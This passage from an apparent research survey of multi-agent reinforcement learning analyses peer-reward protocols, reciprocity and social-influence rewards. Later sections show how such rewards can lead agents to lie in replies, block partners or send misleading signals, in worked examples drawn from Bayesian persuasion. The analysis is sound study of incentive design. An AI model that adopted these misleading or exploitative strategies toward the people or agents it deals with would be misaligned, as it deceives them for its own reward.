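Altmann and colleagues prove that DRIVE makes cooperation dominant in any two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, given full compliance and the persistent defection described above. They also prove that this still holds when the scale of the rewards changes. If a designer multiplies every payoff by 10, MATE's minimum token rises from 1 to 10. If the token stays at 1, a cooperator facing another cooperator gets −8, while a defector facing a cooperator gets −1. DRIVE's differences grow by the same factor as the payoffs, so the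 order of the four outcomes does not change. Adding a constant to every payoff changes neither DRIVE's differences nor MATE's minimum token.

A further theorem covers games played over many steps by policy-gradient learners that normalize their returns, rescaling them to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. For these learners, DRIVE produces the same policy updates before and after the rewards change. The theorem doesn't imply that those updates lead to cooperation. Altmann and colleagues point out that normalization also makes ordinary selfish learners insensitive to scale, and those learners still defect.

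The change in rewards must be the same for every agent within a round of training. If only one agent's rewards double, DRIVE compares numbers on different scales and treats that agent as an exploiter. The proof also doesn't cover changes such as capping rewards. For changes the theorems do cover, the experimental results are consistent with them. DRIVE mostly kept up cooperation in Coin and Harvest as the researchers changed the rewards during training.

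As Altmann and colleagues state, none of this guarantees that learning converges. The theorems concern what each agent would gain by cooperating, while the check in step 1 depends on value estimates that may be wrong, especially early in training.

The extension to larger groups is also limited, because it assumes that each agent plays a separate Prisoner's Dilemma with each neighbour and that DRIVE adjusts each game separately. But in Coin or Harvest, an agent receives one reward that it cannot divide up by neighbour, and the algorithm uses only the lowest reply.

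### When agents do not follow the protocol

In DRIVE, a defector triggers its own penalty by reporting how well it is doing. Altmann and colleagues worked through what happens if it stays silent, or if its victim does. In the standard game, with player 1 defecting and player 2 cooperating, the results are:

| | Defector gets | Cooperator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow the protocol | −3 | 0 |
| Defector sends no request | 0 | −3 |
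| Cooperator sends no reply | 0 | −3 |
| Neither takes part | 0 | −3 |

In the table, two cooperators who follow the protocol get −1 each, with nothing added by the exchange, while a defector that sends no requests gets 0. This suggests that the defector loses little by staying silent. Altmann and colleagues argue that withholding requests gives it no stable advantage, because it also gives up the benefits of mutual exchange. In their appendix, however, they concede that no scheme based on self-reported signals can punish an agent that always defects and never sends a request.

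It matters less in larger groups if the victims stay silent, because one honest neighbour is enough to penalize a defector that sends requests. If all agents can communicate with each other, two compliant agents are enough, one to send requests and one to reply. In a sparser network, every agent must have at least one compliant neighbour.

MATE gives agents more reason to stay in the protocol. With a token of 1, two cooperators get 1 each in the payoff table, while a defector that ignores all penalties gets 0, so an agent does worse by leaving to defect. This incentive exists because MATE doesn't deduct tokens from the sender's reward, and it disappears if agents have to give up reward to send them.

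Phan and colleagues tested deviation by making one agent break the rules in one of three ways: ignoring the protocol entirely, sending no tokens while still accepting them, or sending tokens but disregarding the answers. In four-player Coin, every kind of deviation lowered the group's total reward, though not to the level of selfish learners. Ignoring the protocol led to the least cooperation. In Harvest with twelve agents, where agents communicate only with those nearby, one deviator made no noticeable difference. These tests measured the effect on the group, not whether the deviator earned more than it would have by complying. They also involved only one deviator with fixed behaviour, so they don't show what would happen if agents could learn to deviate.

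The effects of lost messages followed a similar pattern. In Coin, cooperation was already falling when 10% of messages failed, while in Harvest it fell only when the failure rate rose from 40% to 80%.

False replies are more dangerous in DRIVE than in MATE. A MATE agent that falsely answers $-x$ instead of $+x$ lowers the other agent's reward by $2x$ but gains nothing, because the answer does not enter its own reward. In DRIVE, an agent that replies −10 when the true difference is zero takes 10 from the requester and, under the formula, adds 10 to its own reward. DRIVE also uses the lowest reply, so one extreme lie overrides any number of honest answers. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies can impose unjustified penalties and undermine cooperation, and suggest random audits as a possible remedy. Another approach is to reward agents according to how their reports compare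 with those of their peers. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) proves that such scoring can discourage false reports under certain conditions, one of which is that all agents report at the same time. DRIVE does not meet this condition, because the neighbour sees the request before it replies.

### Returning influence through ordinary actions

An agent can also reciprocate without a payment channel. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) trains agents called Reciprocators, which receive an internal reward for returning good or harm through their normal moves in the game. The partner can be an ordinary learner and doesn't have to agree to anything.

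A Reciprocator first estimates how much each action affected the other player. The influence of agent $i$ on agent $j$ is the return $j$ can expect after $i$'s actual action, minus the average return $j$ could expect over all the actions $i$ might have taken, weighted by how likely $i$ was to take them. The Reciprocator then keeps a running balance with its partner:

$$B_t = B_{t-1} + (\text{partner's influence on it}) - (\text{its influence on partner})$$

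At each step, the agent's internal reward is the previous balance multiplied by the agent's current influence on its partner. The agent is therefore rewarded for helping its partner when the balance is positive and for harming its partner when the balance is negative.

In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating raises the other player's payoff by 2. If both players cooperate half the time, and we ignore effects on later rounds, cooperating has an influence of +1 and defecting −1. Suppose the Reciprocator cooperates in the opening round and its partner defects. The balance becomes $-1 - 1 = -2$. In the next round, defecting earns the Reciprocator an internal reward of $(-2)(-1) = 2$, while cooperating earns −2. If it defects and the partner cooperates, the balance returns to zero. This behaviour resembles tit-for-tat, although nobody programmed the moves. In games without labelled moves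 for cooperating and defecting, the agent has to learn which actions help or harm its partner.

Unlike a MATE or DRIVE agent, a Reciprocator changes only its own reward, so it can affect the partner's learning only through what happens in the game, and not at all if no available action helps or harms the partner. It also does not depend on honest reports, but it has to observe everyone's actions and rewards. A partner could try to manipulate the estimate of its normal behaviour, for example by behaving badly for a while so that ordinary conduct looks like a favour. Zhou and colleagues make this harder by estimating that baseline from many past episodes.

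The method left its partner with a good score, which gradient-based shapers tend not to do. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with exact gradients, a naive learner averaged −1.06 against a Reciprocator, which averaged −1.03. The naive learner averaged −1.52 against LOLA and −1.88 against M-FOS. The Reciprocator was also hard to exploit, since M-FOS got only −0.98 against it while the Reciprocator got −1.06. In Coin, a naive learner paired with a Reciprocator shifted towards coins of its own colour, and both players kept collecting coins at close to the best possible pace. M-FOS held the naive learner back by reaching the coins first.

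Cooperation was less steady when the agents learned from sampled play. A partner that always cooperates does what the Reciprocator predicts, so its measured influence drops to zero and it gets no credit. The game's own reward then dominates, and the Reciprocator starts to exploit its partner. The partner defects more in response, its measured influence rises again, and the Reciprocator returns to cooperation. Zhou and colleagues observed this cycle in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. LASE has a related weakness, because its gifts also shrink as cooperation becomes expected.

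Zhou and colleagues set the weight of the internal reward by hand. A Reciprocator still maximizes its reward within a single episode, and it cannot detect whether its reciprocity has changed the partner's behaviour from one episode to the next.

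## Rewarding an agent for its causal influence on others

A Reciprocator earns its internal reward by returning help or harm. Jaques and colleagues designed a simpler social-influence reward that depends only on how much an agent's action changes what another agent does next, so the agent never needs to see the other agents' rewards.

### Comparing an action with its alternatives

At each step, agent $k$ learns from

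$$r^k_t = w_e\, e^k_t + w_c\, c^k_t$$

where $e^k_t$ is its extrinsic reward, $c^k_t$ is its influence reward, and the designer sets the two weights. In the basic version, agent $j$ learns what $k$ has done before choosing its own action. The influence of $k$ on $j$ is calculated as follows:

1. Agent $k$ acts. Record the probability that $j$'s policy now gives to each of $j$'s possible actions.
2. Replace $k$'s action with a counterfactual one, which $k$ could have taken instead, and record $j$'s probabilities again. Repeat this for several counterfactual actions.
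3. Average $j$'s responses, weighting each by how likely $k$ was to take the action that produced it. This average describes how $j$ would act without knowing what $k$ had done.
4. Give $k$ a reward equal to the divergence between $j$'s actual response and its average response.

With several other agents, $k$ receives the sum:

$$c^k_t = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\Big[\, p(a^j_t \mid a^k_t, o^j_t) \;\Big\|\; \sum_{\tilde a} p(\tilde a \mid o^j_t)\; p(a^j_t \mid \tilde a, o^j_t) \Big]$$

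Here $\tilde a$ runs over the actions $k$ might have taken, and $o^j_t$ is what $j$ observes. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities $p$ is from another set $q$:

$$D_{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

It is zero if the two sets are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In step 2, everything except $k$'s action must stay the same, including the memory that $j$'s network carries from earlier steps. Otherwise the measured difference could come from something that happened before $k$ acted.

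Suppose a listener cooperates with probability 0.9 after the influencer plays A and 0.1 after it plays B, and the influencer plays each half the time. The listener's average probability of cooperating is then 0.5. If the influencer plays A, it earns

$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

The agent could earn at most $\ln 2$ here, about 0.69 nats, if the listener always cooperated after A and always defected after B. Playing B also earns 0.37 nats, even though it makes the listener defect.

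The reward also depends on how predictable the influencer is. If it plays A 90% of the time, the listener's average probability of cooperating rises to 0.82. Playing A then earns only 0.03 nats, because the listener does roughly what it usually does, while the rarer B earns 1.24. If the influencer always plays A, it earns nothing. Two players who have settled into constant cooperation therefore get no influence reward, even if each would punish the other for defecting, and the reward gives each a reason to break the routine. This matters less in Cleanup, where a good policy involves different actions at different moments, so an agent can be influential without giving up cooperation.

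### Mutual information and empowerment

Averaged over the influencer's own choices, the reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions:

$$I(a^k; a^j) = \sum_{a^k} p(a^k)\; D_{KL}\big[\, p(a^j \mid a^k) \;\big\|\; p(a^j) \big]$$

where every probability is conditional on the situation. Mutual information measures how much knowing one agent's action helps to predict the other's. It is 0.37 nats in the example with equal frequencies and about 0.15 when the influencer plays A 90% of the time. If either agent always does the same thing, it is zero.

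Mutual information is symmetric, so by itself it does not show who influenced whom. Jaques and colleagues therefore reward the divergence for the particular action the agent took, because they expect this to help the agent learn which of its actions are influential. They also tried other measures of the difference between the two responses and found that the choice of measure mattered little.

The paper gives two reasons why the reward might help learning. More mutual information between agents' actions means closer coordination, and policy-gradient updates can become less noisy when those actions depend explicitly on one another. Neither reason implies that agents will cooperate in a social dilemma, because one agent can exploit another even when the two are closely coordinated.

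The influence reward is closely related to empowerment, an internal reward from research on single agents. An agent has high empowerment when its actions have high mutual information with the future state of its environment, meaning it can bring about many different futures and control which one occurs. Jaques and colleagues describe social influence as empowerment over another agent's actions.

Other researchers have also extended empowerment to groups. Jaques and colleagues describe work by Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), who built video-game opponents that maximized, among other things, the mutual information between their own actions and the player's next state. These opponents tended simply to stay near the player. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), each agent instead seeks control over its own future and treats the others as a source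 of interference. The designer can make an agent selfish or altruistic by choosing whose empowerment it maximizes. This choice isn't available with the influence reward, which has no term for anyone's interests.

### Three versions and what each needs

Jaques and colleagues tested three versions of the reward in Cleanup and Harvest, with five agents in each game.

**Basic influence** calculates the other agents' responses from their actual policies, so it needs central access to those policies during training. The designer also divides the agents into influencers and influenced agents, and the influencers act first at each step, so influence runs in only one direction. If two agents could each respond to the other's action within the same step, the calculation would be circular.

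**Influence through messages** adds a communication channel. At each step, every agent picks one of a small set of symbols, and all the others see it at the next step. The symbols have no built-in meaning, and selfish learners usually fail to use such a channel. Each agent has one policy for acting, which learns only from extrinsic reward, and another for choosing symbols, which also learns from the influence reward. The influence calculation still needs the listeners' policies, but it replaces the agent's previous symbol instead of its action. Jaques and colleagues expect the influence reward to favour useful messages, since listeners can ignore the rest. Because a message affects actions only at the next step, all agents can influence one another.

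**Influence through a learned model** removes the need for central access. Each agent trains an additional network to predict the others' next actions from their previous actions and its own view of the map. It then uses this network to estimate how the others would have responded if it had acted differently. The agent has to see the others' actions but doesn't need access to their policies or rewards.

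The learned model makes the reward less reliable. Suppose the model in the worked example predicts that the listener will cooperate with probability 0.7 after A and 0.3 after B, instead of the true 0.9 and 0.1. The influencer then gets a reward of 0.08 nats instead of 0.37. It would also get 0.08 if the model made the same predictions about a listener that ignored the influencer. To limit such errors, Jaques and colleagues gave the reward only for influence on agents within view, where predictions are more accurate. They acknowledge that this could encourage agents to stay close together, but argue that this is reasonable because people also like to be near others.

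All three versions measure an agent's effect on another agent's next action, whereas LOLA and LIO calculate its effect on what the other agent learns. Any improvement that an influence reward makes to another agent's learning is a by-product.

### Collective returns in Cleanup and Harvest

The table gives the final collective returns that Jaques and colleagues report. The scores for inequity aversion, an internal penalty for unequal rewards, come from Hughes and colleagues' earlier experiments.

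| Method | Information about other agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish learners | None | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | Their rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | Their policies and current actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | Their policies and messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through a learned model | Their actions | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence reward did better than selfish learners in both games, but none beat inequity aversion in both. The learned model was by far the best method in Cleanup but the weakest of the three versions in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues say their agents surpassed the previous best results, but this is true only if one picks a different version for each game.

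Comparing the influence agents with selfish learners also overstates the effect of the reward, because the influence agents had other advantages. In the first experiment, they could condition their policies on other agents' actions even when those agents were out of sight. In the third, learning to predict other agents helped them interpret the map. Jaques and colleagues ran control agents with the same additions but no influence reward, and these did better than plain selfish learners. The influence agents still scored well above the controls, so the reward itself contributed, but by less than the table suggests.

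### How the agents gained influence

To see what the influence agents had learned, Jaques and colleagues examined recordings of high-scoring runs. In one run of Cleanup, only one agent received the influence reward. The other agents wandered about while waiting for apples to appear, but the influencer moved only to go after an apple, so its movements became a signal to the others. When it set off towards an apple that another agent could not see, that agent could infer that there was an apple in that direction. When it stayed still, an agent cleaning the river could infer that no apples had appeared yet. They observed a similar effect in Harvest.

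The formula helps to explain this behaviour. An agent that moves constantly reveals little about the apples, so the others have no reason to respond to its movements. The influencer moved only when there were apples to collect, so its movements were informative, and it earned influence reward each time another agent changed its plans in response. It may also have lost little by standing still, since there was nothing to collect at those times.

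This behaviour helps agents coordinate, but it does not remove the social dilemma. A cleaner that knows there are no apples has less reason to leave the river, so the group wastes less time. But cleaning still earns nothing, and a cleaner that sees the signal for apples still has the same incentive to go and collect them. A peer reward for cleaning, in contrast, gives agents a direct incentive to clean.

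With a message channel, influence agents used symbols more consistently than control agents did, in that a given symbol tended to accompany the same action by its sender. Control listeners showed almost no sign of responding to symbols in a regular way. Among influence agents, listeners' actions did depend strongly on the symbols, but only when influence was at or above its average, and it was above average in less than 10% of steps. Selecting those moments explains some of this dependence, because the influence reward itself measures how strongly a listener's action depends on a symbol. In Cleanup, the best setting gave the message policy no extrinsic reward, so agents learned a useful code from the influence reward alone.

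Jaques and colleagues also built a small test world to check that the reward works as intended. One agent is trapped in a box, and another can either open the box or eat apples from an unlimited supply. After training, ordinary selfish learners opened the box in 0% of episodes, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88%, usually within the first few steps. The influence reward spiked when the box opened.

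The box test shows that an influence reward can make an agent do something that earns it no extrinsic reward. But it is an easy case for cooperation. The most influential action available is also the helpful one, opening the box takes little time away from eating, and the freed agent is not a competitor because the apples never run out.

### How far to trust the scores

The returns come from the best setting that Jaques and colleagues found for each method, run with five random seeds. Picking the best of many settings tends to favour lucky ones, and the influence agents had more hyperparameters to tune, such as the weight of the influence reward and the number of influencers. Jaques and colleagues therefore also plotted the average over the five best settings for each method. The influence agents kept their advantage in that comparison, and also when the collective return was multiplied by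 a measure of equality.

The Harvest averages leave out the high-scoring runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, so leaving them out probably did not inflate the averages. Hughes and colleagues had applied the same rule, which makes the comparison with inequity aversion fairer.

The best basic setting in Cleanup had one influencer among the five agents. It also rewarded the influenced agents for responding to the influencer, whether or not the response led to more apples, an option that Jaques and colleagues found sometimes helped. The score of 190 is therefore weak evidence for rewarding only the influencer. In Harvest, the best basic setting had three influencers and no reward for being influenced, so the much larger improvement there does not have this problem.

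The best weight for the influence reward also varied widely. For agents with a learned model, it was 0.62 in Cleanup and 2.5 in Harvest, compared with 0.15 and 0.22 in the basic version. Jaques and colleagues increased the weight gradually during training. They caution that whether influence leads to cooperation may depend on the game and on how the designer balances influence against extrinsic reward.

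### Attempts to reproduce the effect

Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023), in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, reimplemented the version with a learned model and found much smaller benefits. They trained five agents in Cleanup and Harvest with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and tuned each method's settings. Each agent received a reward for influencing any agent it could see.

In Cleanup, agents with the influence reward did only marginally better than selfish learners. Agents with a curiosity reward, given for encountering things they could not yet predict, did about as well, although curiosity has nothing to do with other agents. Both did far worse than a group in which each agent aimed for a different preset balance between its own rewards and those of the others. In Harvest, the influence reward made no substantial difference.

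Xiang and colleagues also found that the amount of waste a group cleaned correlated strongly with its total reward (a correlation of 0.88). The best group had clearly divided into skilled cleaners and harvesters. The curiosity group had a similar division, with three agents mainly cleaning and two mainly eating, but its agents were less skilled. An agent can therefore need time to become competent at its role as well as an incentive to take it on.

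Training time may explain much of the disagreement with the original results. Xiang and colleagues trained for at most a million steps. In the original basic experiment, Jaques and colleagues took at least 20 million steps just to raise the influence reward to its full weight. The reimplementation therefore suggests that the original gains require a great deal of training, but it does not show that they were spurious.

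Heemskerk's master's thesis, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2020), combined curiosity with empowerment to try to speed up training in the same two games. With PPO, Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that internal rewards significantly changed the outcome, and PPO failed to learn Harvest at all. Heemskerk did not tune the settings, so these results are weak evidence of what the methods could achieve at their best. Still, neither study reproduced the large improvements that Jaques and colleagues found.

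### Rewarding the position to influence

Later researchers changed what counts as influence. In Du, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, the starting point is that an agent can affect others only in certain situations. A robot directly in another's path has a strong influence on it whatever it does next, while a distant robot has little. Their method, SCIC, rewards an agent for reaching situations in which its actions matter. Agent $i$'s influence on agent $j$ is

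$$CI^{ij} = I(S^j_{t+1};\, A^i_t \mid s^i_t)$$

the mutual information between $i$'s action and $j$'s next state, given $i$'s current state. To calculate it, Du and colleagues treat $i$'s actions as if $i$ chose them uniformly at random, whatever its policy actually is.

This changes the incentives in the worked example. Suppose A and B lead the listener to one of two next states with the example's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. SCIC would give the influencer 0.37 nats whether it played A or B, and however often it played each. The agent gains nothing by choosing a rare action, and it does not lose the reward by becoming predictable. But it also earns the reward just for being able to influence the listener, even if it doesn't use that influence.

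Du and colleagues tested SCIC in simple two-dimensional worlds where agents chase prey, spread out over landmarks or form a line. It scored higher than Jaques and colleagues' influence reward in every task. Performance clearly fell when they estimated influence from the actions agents had taken during training instead of assuming uniformly distributed actions. Performance also depended on the weight, and 0.01 was the best of the five values they tried between 0 and 0.5.

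*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures an agent's effect on its surroundings instead of on other agents. A learned model predicts how much the agent's action will change the parts of the state that respond directly to actions. The method then subtracts the average change expected under the agent's current policy, so an action with an unusually small effect gets a negative score, whereas a divergence is never negative. Because the score always averages zero over the agent's own choices, an agent cannot increase its expected reward by moving to a situation where it has more influence. It can only favour actions with larger effects in its current situation, whereas SCIC rewards an agent only for the situation it is in.

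### Delayed influence and a test of its value

An action may take several steps to influence another agent. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two predators chasing prey. If one steps aside, its partner's next move may not change, but a few steps later the partner can reach a better position for the capture. A measure of influence on only the next step would miss this. The predator could also have a large effect by getting in its partner's way, and a plain influence reward would encourage that.

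MAGIC addresses both problems. At each step it does the following:

1. A learned model simulates the next three steps after the agent's actual action.
2. The model repeats the simulation with alternative actions, 64 of them in the main experiments. Everything else starts out the same, and after the first step all agents follow their current policies.
3. MAGIC measures how far apart the teammates end up in the actual and alternative futures, and averages the differences into an influence score $c_i$.
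4. It multiplies the score by a number $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, which is larger the better the step turned out for the team. The agent's internal reward is $\lambda\, \kappa\, c_i$, where $\lambda$ is a fixed weight.

MAGIC judges how well a step turned out by calculating the same quantity that MATE agents use to decide whether to send a token, but it does so from the team's reward and an estimate of the team's future return.

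Yu and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter. In the predator game, the full version reached a return of 57.6. Without the multiplier $\kappa$ it reached 47.3, and with only one step of lookahead it reached 41.8. The results were similar on three maps from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, where each agent controls one unit in a video-game battle. The table gives the average share of battles won.

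| Method | Battles won |
|---|---|
| MAPPO (no influence reward) | 75.6% |
| One step ahead, with $\kappa$ | 82.5% |
| Three steps ahead, without $\kappa$ | 84.4% |
| Three steps ahead, with $\kappa$ | 88.8% |

Looking further ahead helped only up to a point. With eight steps, agents won 74.7% of battles, and with ten they won 68.2%, both worse than with no influence reward. Errors in the learned model accumulate with each simulated step. At ten steps, the model's predictions no longer distinguished actions with large effects from actions with small ones, so the reward was close to noise. Computing influence with a learned model of other agents therefore involves a trade-off between missing delayed effects and rewarding effects that aren't real.

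The multiplier is also imprecise because it is the same for every agent. An agent that got in a teammate's way still earns a reward if the others made the step a success. *CARGO* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, instead combines an agent's influence on another's next action with the value of that action to the team, so the reward depends on which action the influence led to.

These results do not carry over directly to social dilemmas. SCIC, MAGIC and CARGO train agents that share a team reward, which determines what counts as useful influence. Selfish agents in Cleanup have no shared standard. If $\kappa$ depended on the influencer's own reward, the agent would get more reward for influence that benefited itself, even when that influence harmed others. If it depended on the group's total reward, every agent would have to know the others' rewards, and not needing them was one of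 the main advantages of the influence reward. Jaques and colleagues suggested a possible compromise, in which agents simulate how their actions affect another agent's expected return. The Reciprocator later used a similar measure, but it also has to observe the other agent's rewards.

### Influence as a way to explore

Some methods reward influence to help agents discover useful behaviour they would rarely find alone. Du and colleagues describe EITI, a 2020 method that rewards an agent for the mutual information between its recent path and the next states of the other agents. Agents then seek places where they can affect one another, such as a switch that opens a door for another agent.

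*PIMAEX* (2025) combines influence with curiosity by rewarding agents for influencing their peers in ways that lead to new states. The reward therefore depends on what the influence leads to as well as its size, but agents don't need to know whether it benefits the group. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) rewards each agent for what it personally adds to the group's exploration. This is meant to prevent several agents from covering the same ground when each explores for itself.

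Exploration could help in a game like Cleanup, where selfish learners may never discover how many apples a clean river produces. But a reward for reaching new states should fade as the agents become familiar with the game. If cleaning still earns the cleaner nothing by then, the agents will have no reason to keep cooperating, even though they have discovered how.

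## When an influence reward favours harmful influence

An influence reward measures how much one agent changes another's behaviour, whether or not the change helps anyone. Jaques and colleagues concede that "it may be possible to influence another agent in a non-cooperative way", although they argue that influence through messages avoids this problem.

### Clearing a path and blocking it

Suppose a path leads to an apple, and an influencer clears the path, piles obstacles on it or leaves it alone, each a third of the time. The other agent takes the path with the probabilities below, and whenever it does, it gets the apple, which is worth 1.

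| Influencer's action | Chance the other takes the path | Influence reward (nats) | Other's expected reward, compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears the path | 0.9 | 0.37 | +0.4 |
| Leaves it alone | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocks the path | 0.1 | 0.37 | −0.4 |

Clearing the path and blocking it earn the same influence reward because the formula measures only how far the other agent's probabilities move. Leaving the path alone earns nothing, so the influencer has a reason to interfere, and its extrinsic reward determines how. If it can eat any apple the other agent misses, blocking is the better choice.

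This changes how to read the box test, in which influence agents learned to free a trapped partner. Jaques and colleagues describe the effect of opening the box as prosocial "in this case". If the partner started free and the special action trapped it, the formula would reward trapping it, provided this changed the partner's behaviour as much as freeing it did. A trapped agent has few useful responses left, so trapping it may reduce the influence available later in the episode. This might deter the influencer, but only if the partner is easier to influence when free.

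### Why steady help earns almost nothing

In the earlier example, the listener cooperates with probability 0.9 after the influencer plays A and 0.1 after it plays B. The influencer gets a larger influence reward for whichever action it plays less often. Suppose A is helpful and B is harmful. The table shows the influence reward for each, in nats.

| How often the influencer helps | Reward for helping | Reward for harming |
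|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 0.03 | 1.24 |
| 99% | under 0.001 | 1.69 |

The more reliably an agent helps, the more it earns from a rare act of harm. As its help approaches certainty, the difference between the two rewards approaches 1.76 nats. Suppose helping also earns the influencer $c$ more extrinsic reward than harming, and the influence reward has weight $w$. Ignoring later rounds, constant help is then the best policy only if

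$$c \geq 1.76\,w$$

If $c$ is 1, any weight above about 0.57 makes occasional harm worthwhile. At a weight of 1, the influencer does best by helping about 85% of the time and harming the rest. A partner that retaliates would make harming less worthwhile, so the effect should be weaker in repeated games. By the same calculation, an agent that nearly always harms gets a large reward for occasional help.

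SCIC, Du and colleagues' method, treats all the influencer's actions as equally likely, which removes this incentive to be unpredictable. But it still rewards the power to block a path as much as the power to clear one.

### The argument that messages are safe

Jaques and colleagues give two reasons why influence through messages should not have this problem. A listener is free to ignore a message that contains nothing valuable. Also, the policy that chooses the listener's actions is trained only on extrinsic reward, so it should respond to a message only if doing so helps it earn more. They conclude that an influential message must be useful to the listener.

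They tested this by sampling 100 combinations of settings and random seeds in each game. Agents that were more influenced by messages tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. These correlations fit the argument, but they could also arise because settings that help an agent learn to play well may also help it learn to use messages. They also compare more-influenced agents with less-influenced ones, so they cannot show how much better the listeners would have done with fully honest messages.

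Jaques and colleagues add that the result may depend on agents meeting repeatedly. Over repeated meetings, listeners learn to ignore a speaker that sends unreliable messages, so the speaker loses influence. A one-shot encounter doesn't give the speaker this reason to be reliable.

### Persuading a judge who is free to ignore the evidence

Economists have studied a stricter version of this situation, in which the listener is perfectly rational and the speaker cannot lie. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) opens with the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to order, and must report the result honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

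With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone, since guilt is less likely than innocence. A fully informative investigation leads to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three sevenths of the innocent. The share of defendants it incriminates is

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = 0.6$$

Half of these defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty.

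The judge gains nothing from this. She convicts all the guilty but also wrongly convicts 30% of all defendants, so she is right in 70% of cases, the same as if she ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone. Jaques and colleagues' two conditions therefore guarantee only that a rational listener does no worse than it would by ignoring the messages, and the speaker can keep all the benefit beyond that.

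The prosecutor has an interest in the verdict, but an influence reward can favour misleading evidence even when the agent presenting it has no such interest. The table shows the reports' influence, calculated with the influence formula based on what the judge knows before each report arrives, and averaged over cases.

| Investigation | Convictions | Judge is right | Influence reward (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
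| Uninformative | 0% | 70% | 0 |
| Fully informative | 30% | 100% | 0.61 |
| Best for the prosecutor | 60% | 70% | 0.67 |
| Most influential | 50% | 80% | 0.69 |

The influence reward is highest when the two verdicts are equally common. An investigator could achieve this by incriminating two sevenths of the innocent defendants. An investigator who cared only about influence would therefore mislead the judge in some cases, though less often than the prosecutor would.

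### Do learning agents end up in the same place?

The judge works out her best response exactly, while a learning agent has to find it by trial and error. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) tests learners in a similar problem. A professor recommends students to a recruiter, and a third of the students are strong. The professor gets 1 for every student hired. The recruiter gets 1 for hiring a strong student and −1 for hiring a weak one. If the professor recommended students honestly, each would average one third per student.

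Both agents learned only from their own rewards over 200,000 interactions. The professor committed to a strategy for writing letters for 50 students at a time, and the recruiter could see that strategy. Over 100 trials, the professor averaged 0.54 and the recruiter 0.06. Repetition kept the letters informative enough to be worth reading, but the professor still misrepresented some weak students as strong. The professor's most common strategies used one signal for every strong student and for 45% of the weak ones. That signal was a recommendation in some cases and the absence of one in others, and the recruiter learned to read both.

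Sreenivas and Larson then varied how much the listener could see for itself. In a ten-by-ten grid world, a receiver wanted apples, while a sender that saw the whole grid advised it on each move. When the sender wanted only diamonds, the results depended on the receiver's view:

| | Receiver sees about 10% of the grid | Receiver sees about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver's reward without advice | −20.8 | 11.7 |
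| Receiver's reward with advice | −6.3 | 35.3 |
| Apples collected | 14.6 | 56.6 |
| Diamonds collected | 68.5 | 17.8 |

The receiver did better with advice in both cases, as Jaques and colleagues' argument predicts. But the receiver with the narrow view spent most of its time collecting diamonds, which were worth nothing to it. When the sender also wanted only apples, the same receiver earned 53.7. The usefulness of the messages therefore depended on how closely the agents' interests matched and how well the receiver could do alone.

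In *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) trained two neural-network agents on the same recommendation game and found that the outcome also depended on how the sender learned. A sender using the ordinary policy gradient was ignored, which was the worst outcome for both agents. When Lin and colleagues added a constraint that kept the messages worth following, the sender reached its own best outcome. An older method, which passes the receiver's learning signal back into the sender's network, led to honest letters. Lin and colleagues note that Jaques and colleagues' work, where listeners respond only some of the time, lacks this constraint, and they regard that as a weakness.

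A receiver could in principle demand more honesty, as when the recruiter refuses to hire anyone until the letters improve, accepting a loss now for better information later. But ordinary learners that update only on past rewards have no direct way to plan this. Learning can also make a receiver easier to exploit. *Bayesian Persuasion* assumes a receiver that always responds optimally, but *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023) shows that a sender can sometimes do much better against one that is still learning.

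### Language models rewarded for changing minds

Experiments with language models show what agents may do when they can send more than a few symbols. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to play a version of *Among Us*. Four crewmates try to identify a hidden imposter who is killing them. Before and after each message, the game asks every crewmate whom it would vote for. The speaker's reward is

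$$r = B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}}$$

where $B$ is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates give to the true imposter. Unlike a plain influence reward, this one has a sign, because moving the others away from the truth gives a negative reward.

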